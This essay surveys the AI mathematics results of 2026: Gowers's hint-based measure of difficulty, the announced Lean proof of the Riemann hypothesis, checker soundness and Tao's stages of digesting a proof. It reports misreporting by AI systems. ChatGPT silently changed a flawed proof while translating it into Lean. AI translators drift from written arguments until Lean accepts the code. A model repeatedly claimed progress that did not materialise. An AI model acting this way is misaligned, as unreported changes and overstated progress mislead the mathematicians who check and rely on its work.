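Some pruning clearly isn't understanding. Chess programs skip a line of play as soon as simple bookkeeping shows that it can't affect the choice of move, and the same rule works for any game of that type. Other pruning reflects experience. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated a leading Go champion in 2016, has a neural network that gives each legal move a probability, so the program spends its time on a few promising ones.

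Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, calls a learned preference like this an implicit concept. It changes the order in which a solver explores the available moves, whereas an explicit concept adds a new move. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A solver can try one arrangement after another, but each failure reveals almost nothing about the rest. Or they can notice that every domino covers one square of each colour and that the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so no arrangement works. Better judgement about where to put the next domino would never lead to that argument.

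Asvin G. holds that a language model's concepts stay fixed while it works on a single problem, as AlphaGo's do during a game. This seems hasty, because even though the network's weights stay fixed after training, a model can write down a new definition as it works and use it from then on, much as a person does on paper. The network's design doesn't rule out models introducing good definitions, but whether they do has to be tested.

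Pruning may also depend on habit or on reasons. A solver with good habits prefers techniques that have worked on similar problems, while one with reasons can see why an approach is bound to fail. Both may reach the same proof, but their choices differ when the problem changes so that the usual technique no longer works. If understanding is a set of abilities, then still pruning well after such changes is part of understanding a subject. Solving an open problem is some evidence of this ability, because the solver could not have copied the solution. The evidence is stronger the further the solution lay from what experts already knew.

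### Gowers on hints

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposed a way to measure that distance in his part of the May 2026 commentary by Alon and colleagues. He defines a proof's difficulty as the length, in bits (yes-or-no choices), of the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof by herself. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after a standard measure of how far a piece of data can be compressed.

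An expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof once the hints are known. Ten bits give 1,024 possibilities, and 30 bits give about a billion. Because each extra bit doubles the number, a solver with a thousand times more computing power can replace only about ten more bits of insight with blind trial.

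Gowers also counts more bits for a more surprising hint. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to state, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But an expert who thinks there is only a one-in-16 chance of a counterexample learns four bits from the hint, because halving four times gives one in 16. He had thought a little about the unit distance problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

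For the unit distance result, the next hint would be to generalise the best known construction, a square grid. A third, which Will Sawin suggested, is to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while keeping the primes involved bounded in size. An expert might need more help after that, but Gowers thinks the whole list of hints would be fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, on how many different distances a set of points must have, would need a much longer list. He admits he is "speculating wildly".

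If he is right, the experts' decades of failure are weaker evidence than they appear. Thomas Bloom writes in the same commentary that, to find the construction, a mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Paul Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid to other number systems, and know the relevant algebraic number theory. If one suitable mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. A problem can therefore stay open for 80 years because few people look in the right place. A model trained on a vast literature that can keep trying approaches without tiring has an advantage on such problems, and that advantage need not involve deeper understanding.

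### A nose for progress

Three months later, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models still lacked a "nose", a mathematician's sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to give it up. A person with a good nose can find a solution in a search tree too large for any computer to search with moderate ability and brute force.

His evidence came from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro about open problems. It often proposed approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also frequently reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. He found this encouraging at first, but no longer did after it had happened five times without any progress.

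Gowers gives two reasons why models might not develop a nose for fruitful directions on their own. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so models have little data from which to learn which directions are fruitful. And a system that can explore many dead ends has less need to avoid them. He suggests penalising dead ends during training to see whether this changes the kinds of problem a model can solve. He also thinks it quite possible that models will develop a nose within a year or two without any such change.

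This is a more modest challenge to the argument from success than Block's machine, because it allows that the model may understand something. The model may recognise a promising step less reliably than a good mathematician does, and make up the difference with knowledge and speed.

This is hard to test, as Gowers says, because an idea that seems to show a model's deep thought may come from a person's deep thought in the literature. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a high-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three lie on a line. The method used to solve it was unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians quickly found further uses for it. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that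 when a model produces such a proof, people will argue about whether the method was in the training data.

### Combining known techniques

In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) attributes the solutions of the preceding months to the models' exposure to the entire mathematical literature and their tirelessness. He credits Matthew Ballard with observing that all the problems they solved could be cracked by "cobbling together available techniques". In reinforcement learning, each move earns credit only if the whole attempt succeeds. Avigad thinks that this produces superhuman cleverness but may miss creativity and higher-level strategy. Bernhard Riemann's 1854 lecture founded a new kind of geometry. Its benefits were so diffuse and took so long to appear that no training score could have rewarded his choices.

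*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) similarly divides the results up to August into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and finds no case in which a model had built a substantial new theory. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) treats language models as cultural technologies, ways of passing on what a community has produced. On that view, mathematicians can be proud of a good idea in a model's output, because the model drew on their ideas. Guillen felt vindicated when Tristan Buckmaster, who had found a fluid-dynamics result with Levent Alpöge, gave considerable credit for it to the ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

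This offers another explanation of success, in which much of the understanding belongs to the people who developed the techniques. But human mathematicians also combine techniques they learned from others, as Zagier did in his one-sentence proof. The presence of each technique in the literature also doesn't explain how the model selected the right ones. With thousands of techniques available, finding a combination that fits is itself a search problem. Twenty techniques can be chosen in order from a list of 1,000 in nearly 10⁶⁰ ways.

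### Computation in place of concepts

Klainerman thinks people depend on concepts because they are slow at calculation. They compensate by using principles and structures to build the crucial steps of a calculation into a theory, where those steps look natural and are easy to check. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel with Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of degree five or more, and Galois found the reason in the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's ideas transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof.

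The damaged chessboard shows how computation can take the place of a concept. A person needs the colouring argument, but a program can search every possible arrangement of dominoes instead, since even a complete board has only about 13 million coverings. On a board of 100 by 100 squares, exhaustive search becomes infeasible, while counting colours is as easy as before. Success on the small board would therefore be little evidence that the program had found the colouring idea, while success on the large board would be much better evidence.

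So the second premise of the argument from success depends on how much computing a solver can do. It is roughly true of people, who run out of computing power very early. A machine can go further before it needs concepts, but exponential growth ensures that it eventually reaches that point. Even people can sometimes push past it by hard work. Klainerman's own proof that certain black holes are stable fills well over 2,000 pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter, more conceptual proof.

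### What the results of October and November changed

Most of these views are older than the Riemann proof, and some are older than OpenAI's mass release of 6 October.

| View | When stated | In the light of the later results |
|---|---|---|
| Asvin G.: models cannot create a concept while working on a problem | 2026 | Undecided |
| Gowers: a short sequence of hints would have been enough for the unit distance result | May 2026 | Unaffected, and he expected harder results soon |
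| Gowers: the most notable results are examples and counterexamples | 12 August 2026 | Out of date |
| Gowers: models lack a nose | 12 August 2026 | Weaker, but not refuted |
| *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*: the results are low-hanging fruit | August 2026 | Out of date |
| Guillen: the results draw on the community's ideas | 12 September 2026 | Unaffected |
| Avigad: the solutions combine available techniques | 5 October 2026 | Possibly still true, but less of a limitation |
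| Klainerman: AI has not shown that it can invent concepts | October 2026, after the mass release | Undecided |

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every non-trivial zero of the zeta function, so its proof is not an example or a counterexample in Gowers's sense. The proof also weakens the suspicion that the famous problems AI solves are ones that happen to be easy for it. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people could reasonably suspect this of earlier results, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem they had most often named in advance as a warning sign. According to Zador, Terence Tao said as late as October that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050 as a date for further progress.

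Guillen's view still holds, but for a different reason. His essay opens by imagining that a language model has located the zeros of the zeta function, so he had already decided what he would think if a model solved a hard problem.

It is harder to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found nothing of the first sort in the Riemann proof. His map gives some support to the possibility of a new connection. He sorted the files of five Lean proofs into 35 fields, and the Riemann proof drew on 12 of them, more than any other proof. It also had the largest share of links between fields, at 29%. He did the sorting automatically, partly from file names, so these figures are rough.

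*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations. The estimate uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, together with other established tools of modern number theory. People have explained this estimate less than any other part of the proof. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of the theorem but does not prove the arithmetic bound that the derivation needs. The claim that the proof only combines known techniques is therefore best supported for the two transformations.

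Alpöge complicates the matter further, because he steered Claude towards two ideas that were, in Gowers's terms, hints. The Riemann proof may need a very long sequence of hints, but Claude had to find only some of them itself.

### Understanding without explaining

Srinivasa Ramanujan is a famous counterexample to the argument from silence. In 1913, while a clerk in Madras, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 theorems with almost no proofs. He said that a goddess gave him his formulas in dreams. Many of the theorems were correct, some were new and deep, and few people would deny that he understood the series and fractions he wrote about. But his formulas on prime numbers were wrong. Hardy later remarked that they were what the theory might be if the zeta function had no complex zeros, which are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Ramanujan explained as little about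 the subjects he had mastered as about the one he hadn't, so Hardy could not tell from his silence which ones he understood. Hardy learned more by checking the formulas and working with him.

Experts in general know things that they can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's standard example was recognising a face, which people do reliably without being able to say how. Klainerman quotes Einstein as saying that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Gowers's intuition is another example. He concedes that he can't say exactly what it means to dig deeper into a problem until the solution reveals itself, and hopes that experienced researchers will know what he means.

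A defender of the argument could reply that a proof is different from a face, because part of understanding a proof is being able to fill in a step or say where an assumption matters. That seems right, and it suggests a more plausible second premise, that anyone who understands a proof can answer at least some questions about it. With that premise, though, the lack of an explanation counts against the model only if someone has asked it for one.

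Alpöge chose to publish only the Lean code for the Riemann proof, which a proof checker can verify without commentary, so the lack of an explanation in the release doesn't show that the model had none to offer. By the next day Rubinstein had posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with Claude and two other companies' AI systems, and a day later it had grown to 265 pages. The guide reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses without proving any of them outright, so its explanation is incomplete but not negligible. In the unit distance case the first premise is false. Alon and colleagues quote a passage of the model's working that considers whether the enormous degree of certain algebraic constructions might be "a source of possible counterexamples", and then turns to number fields.

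Explanations are imperfect evidence too. A model that explains a finished proof in a new session has to read it as an outsider would, and may give reasons that played no part in the search. It may also repeat phrases from the literature, as a student can recite a proof without following it. A bad explanation would be stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than a missing one. If a model had the Lean code and still could not tell number theorists why a much shorter chain of theta lifts fails, that would be some evidence for a conclusion so far drawn only from the absence of an explanation.

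## What a computer-checked proof establishes

By 21 November 2026 mathematicians had good reason to accept the Riemann hypothesis as proved, although nobody could yet explain the whole proof. A zero-knowledge proof can give certainty with even less understanding, because one person convinces another that a claim is true while revealing nothing about why. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published the best-known example in 1986.

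It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that the two ends of every line differ. Finding one for a large graph can be extremely hard. Suppose Peggy knows a three-colouring and wants to convince Victor that it exists without showing it to him. They repeat the following steps many times:

1. Peggy swaps the three colours around at random, for example by turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red. She writes each point's new colour on a card and seals each card in its own envelope.
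2. Victor picks a line at random.
3. Peggy opens the envelopes for the two ends of that line, and Victor checks that the colours differ.

If Peggy has no valid colouring, at least one line must fail the test. In a graph with m lines, Victor therefore catches her with probability at least 1/m in each round, and her chance of surviving k rounds is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. With 100 lines and 2,000 rounds, this bound is about two in a billion.

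Victor ends up almost certain, but he has learned nothing about the colouring. In each round he sees two different colours chosen at random, which he could have produced himself by rolling dice. He can't combine what he sees in different rounds, because Peggy reshuffles the colours every time. He also can't convince anyone else, because he could have made up his record of the rounds.

The method also works for theorems. A computer can turn the question of whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when such a proof exists, and it can turn the proof into the colouring. Encryption replaces the envelopes. In principle, Alpöge could have convinced others that he had a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without releasing any of it.

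He released all of the code, so anyone can search it for the reasons, but its length makes this hard. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, estimate that a mathematician reading 1,000 steps an hour would need centuries to finish a formal proof with billions of steps.

### Earlier proofs that were too long to read

Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Appel and Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ, settling a question Francis Guthrie had raised in 1852. They did this by showing that no map can be the smallest one that needs five colours. They compiled a list of small arrangements of countries, 1,936 of them according to Yu and Jia, and proved that a smallest such map would have to contain at least one. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that if a map needs five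 colours and contains one of these arrangements, some smaller map also needs five.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had checked the whole proof of the four-color theorem by hand, or could. He imagined Martians who trust a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives ordinary proofs, but later he reports only that he has checked a result himself, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted form of argument. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had much the same form, and that accepting the theorem meant allowing a kind of experiment in mathematics.

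Mathematicians still only partly understand the proof of the four color theorem. They understood the overall plan from the start, since it goes back to a failed proof by Alfred Kempe in 1879. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a proof with only 633 arrangements to check, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, but both still rely on a computer to check the cases. Three decades of work made the theorem more certain without explaining why every case works out.

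Specialists could follow the plan of the proof of the Kepler conjecture before they were certain the proof was correct. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with several hundred pages of argument and gigabytes of computer calculation. After years of work, the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators therefore wrote a formal proof, finishing in 2014. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took about 500,000 lines and 20 years of human labour.

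The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The number 7,825 belongs to several such triples, including 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825². If the first pair is red and the second pair is blue, 7,825 can't be either colour. The theorem implies that every acceptable colouring of the smaller numbers produces such a clash, but the proof doesn't explain why. It is a 200-terabyte record of a search through cases, which takes a computing cluster about two days to recheck. Ten years later, it's still not clear that there is anything more to understand, because 7,825 may just happen to be the point at which no colouring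 works.

People can write unreadably long proofs without computers. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are for whole numbers. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 10,000 journal pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages. Specialists understood the proof collectively, each knowing some parts well. A project to rewrite the proof in a more unified form published its first volume in 1994 and was still adding volumes in the 2020s, and other mathematicians used the theorem freely in the meantime.

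Yu and Jia suggest that machine proofs differ from these older, very long proofs because they are hard to compress. The Riemann proof is an early counterexample, at least in length, since Sernau's version cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days.

Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. In 2020, the number theorist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a difficult proof of his own that he still had doubts about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in Lean by 2022. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team also used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof, although they did not fully understand it. But these volunteers built the formal proof themselves and had to decide what each piece was for, which nobody has to do when an AI system writes the code.

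### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, his blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI system. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem that people have in mind. As an example, he defines FermatsLastTheorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the definition, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

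A mistake that made the formal statement false would soon come to light, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous. For example, if someone restricted the Riemann hypothesis to zeros within a distance of 1,000 from the real axis, calculations from the 1930s would be enough to prove the restricted version, and Lean would accept the proof. Lean can compare one formal statement with another, but the intended theorem exists in textbooks and in people's heads, so people have to judge whether the formal version means the same thing.

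For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces Mathlib's two-line definition. In words, if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. A reader needs to know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions to see why excluding 1 is harmless.

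The definition also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which people can test by checking whether the function behaves as it should. For example, Mathlib includes a proof that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, as Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted the statement carefully.

Other statements are much harder to judge. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, since an error in the definition of one group would probably make the list incomplete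 and the statement false.

He also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem has been checked.

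### Whether the proof is valid

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without an error. Huge proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors on the day of the release, and by the next day dozens of people had reported the same result.

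Code that compiles may not prove the theorem it appears to prove. An AI-written library could redefine an important term or add an axiom that assumes the answer. To rule this out for the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the theorem using only Mathlib, with the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

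Buzzard's last question, as Torres summarises it, is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. This had happened four months earlier. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it although it was invalid. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual definition. The false proof also got past nanoda, a separately written checker, but only in an outdated version with an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

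Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a pessimistic conclusion from this. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although the bugs were found in a deliberate search, not in a proof that anyone had believed.

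A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker itself is sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes work on such a proof for con-leche, a checker written in Lean. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof that it is sound, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets everything con-leche accepts as a statement about sets and shows that every accepted theorem is true under that interpretation. Therefore, if set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a contradiction. A bug in Lean's compiler could still corrupt the running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure.

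The table gives the results for the Riemann proof, mostly from Sutherland's log.

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Independent checker in Rust | Accepted the proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Independent checker in Lean, with a soundness proof still in progress | Accepted all the files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
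| con-leche | Checker with a soundness proof | Accepted the proof in just over three minutes |
| con-ron | Translation of con-leche, with a proof that it matches | An older version did not support one construction and gave no verdict; accepted by 21 November |

The checks do not rely on Claude alone, although it helped find the Riemann proof, wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run his checks. Lean's kernel and nanoda do not depend on con-leche, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Rubinstein also ran six checkers on the shorter version of 25 November, and all of them accepted it. The theorem could still be unproved only if several programs with different designs had flaws that let through the same false proof, which is much less likely than an overlooked mistake in a long written argument.

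### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Most AI results that come with a formal proof also have a written one, and Lean can accept the formal proof even when the written one is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Their simplest example is the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. (At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1.) ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

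*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports similar differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Lean proof released with it, which is about 230,000 lines long. OpenAI's result is that solutions of the equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper concerns an operation that undoes a certain kind of differentiation. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper and the Lean code also use different methods to bound the same quantity, which involves the fluid's pressure, and bound it by different expressions.

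The mismatch over derivatives looks harmless. In the paper's argument, undoing the differentiation loses one factor of the frequency, so the four extra derivatives leave terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency. A sum of such terms converges in two dimensions, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean version uses one more, which makes it weaker than necessary, but this is unlikely to matter because the functions in question have derivatives of every order. The pressure bound is harder to assess, because neither version obviously implies the other.

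The Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, as Bastounis and colleagues accept, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they show that Lean has not verified the paper. Referees therefore still have to check its lemmas in the usual way, and anyone who wants to use a lemma elsewhere can't rely on Lean's check of the main theorem. People who read the paper to learn why the theorem holds are also studying an argument that no program has checked.

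*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes this dispute as being about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but the two worked examples concern steps inside the proof. A mismatch in the main statement would be much more serious, because Lean might then have verified the wrong theorem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that by 20 September nobody outside OpenAI appeared to have announced a check of whether the formal statements matched the Clay Institute's problem.

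Mismatches arise because an AI system translating a proof revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written argument. If that argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the Lean proof back into prose doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can solve. This limit applies to handling every possible text, so it doesn't prevent a faithful translation of a particular paper.

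The Riemann proof did not have this problem at first because, as Torres points out, there was no written version that could differ from the Lean code. The problem will arise as people write one. If an explanation seems convincing but departs from the code, checking the code will not show that the explanation is correct.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede argue that even a perfect match between code and theorem would not make a proof intelligible. They distinguish intelligible proofs, the kind found in textbooks and on blackboards, from purely logical proofs, which a program can check without anyone grasping the ideas. Readers of an intelligible proof can, in principle, check the argument themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. They also gain ideas they can use elsewhere. If a solution must offer people this kind of insight,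 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one could understand would leave the problem unsolved.

This is a better objection than Tymoczko's, because it would still apply if computers never made mistakes. The zero-knowledge protocol supports the objection, since few people would say that Victor has a proof, however sure he is. But Victor's evidence is useless to anyone else, whereas a Lean proof is public and anyone can recheck it. A Lean proof therefore meets the demand that mathematicians be able to share a proof, but not that they be able to understand it.

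The best reply draws on the standard explanation of how written proofs work, which De Toffoli and Duede themselves mention. On that explanation, a written proof establishes its conclusion despite its gaps because someone could in principle turn it into a formal proof. If a written proof gets its authority from a formal proof that nobody has written, a formal proof that actually exists can hardly have less authority. Similarly, the philosopher Paul Teller argued against Tymoczko in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. On this view, a theorem is proved once a valid proof exists, and an explanation is an additional benefit.

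Hilbert's definition of proof mentions only axioms and rules, not readers. It is weak evidence of what mathematicians meant by "proof", because they accepted it without following it. Nesterov, who quotes the definition, says he knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to publish a proof written strictly in Hilbert's system.

How they use theorems is better evidence. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's Lean code proves the part of that hypothesis that Miller's test needs, so mathematicians now know the test works, whether or not they understand why. Someone who values mathematics mainly for its reliability, as Hales does, gets most of what they want from the code. Intelligible arguments can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a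 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in it within hours.

The stricter definition, under which a theorem is proved only when people understand the proof, also implies that a theorem could become unproved when the last specialists die. This is a real worry with the classification of finite simple groups. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that a proof need only be intelligible in principle. But then the Riemann proof may already qualify, since nobody has shown that people are incapable of understanding its ideas.

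So it makes more sense to call the Riemann hypothesis proved and to treat the lack of an explanation as unfinished work. The Lean and Mathlib communities took this view when they certified the proof and looked forward to efforts to explain its new ideas. But fewer people may do that work if the credit goes to whoever has the certificate first. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were already using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. De Toffoli and Duede's demand for intelligibility would give them a reason to complete the write-up if it were treated as a standard for when a problem is finished, rather than as a definition of proof.

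## How well mathematicians understand the AI results of 2026

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that explaining a proof is part of solving the problem. The essay grew out of his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. He starts with the simplest goal mathematicians could set themselves, solving as many open problems as possible, and keeps adding what that goal leaves out. He ends up with five stages:

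1. Someone produces a proof.
2. People or a program such as Lean verify it.
3. Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and next to the results it belongs with.

In a wider sense, digestion is all the work of simplifying, explaining, connecting and teaching a proof, so it covers the last three stages. Tao writes that at the final stage a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". For example, Leonhard Euler first proved Fermat's theorem on sums of two squares in the 1740s with a long argument that steps down from one number to a smaller one, but students now often learn the proof with Gaussian integers. Tao thinks this stage is the slowest and the most valuable. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being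 first to a proof and more for refereeing, exposition and textbooks. He also points out that AI models learned from theories that people had spent centuries digesting.

His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. The rule suits journals, where publication signals that the work is finished. But applying it to every kind of release would hold back other people's work, because outsiders could begin simplifying the Riemann proof only after Alpöge posted code that he couldn't fully explain.

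Fluent prose doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Tao finds that AI-written papers often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. In papers by people, readers can tell where the difficulty lies from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and too much polishing removes these signs. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. Still, the models' writing is sometimes good enough. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Tao describes, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the answers of four AI systems for correctness and exposition, and for seven of the problems, at least one answer needed at most minor revisions.

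One can judge how far a result has moved through these stages by what its authors released, how soon people could explain it, who explained it, and what new mathematics followed.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give about n pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more, about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, but this exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent approaches 1 for every arrangement. In May, OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

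The grid has many pairs of points at distance 1 because of sums of two squares. Dividing the Gaussian integers by 5 gives a fine grid, and since 3² + 4² = 5², a move by (3 + 4i)/5 between grid points has length exactly 1. Counting all the signs and orders, along with the moves by 1 and i, there are 12 such moves. Dividing by 65 = 5 × 13 instead gives 36. Each further prime of the form 4k + 1 triples the number of moves, but it also makes the grid finer, so the number of points in the same patch of the plane grows much faster than the number of moves.

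The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. In the Gaussian integers, 5 splits into one pair of factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Algebraic number theory has larger systems in which an ordinary prime splits into f such pairs, with f as large as one likes. Suppose each pair multiplies the number of points by N and the number of moves by u, after allowing for moves that lead out of the patch. Then there are n = Nᶠ points and roughly Nᶠ × uᶠ unit distances. This product equals n^(1+ε), where ε = log u / log N doesn't shrink as f grows.

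The points start out as a lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. The proof takes the points inside a box and keeps only one coordinate of each, which places them in the plane. It uses number systems called CM fields, in which a move that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so such a move can't carry a point far outside the box.

The count could fail if larger number systems are too sparse or if their numbers factorise into primes in more than one way. The proof handles non-unique factorisation by sorting the possible combinations of prime factors into h classes, where h measures how badly unique factorisation fails. At least one class contains 1/h or more of the combinations, and comparing the members of that class produces moves of length 1. A theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplies an infinite tower of number systems in which neither h nor the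 sparseness grows too large for the count to work.

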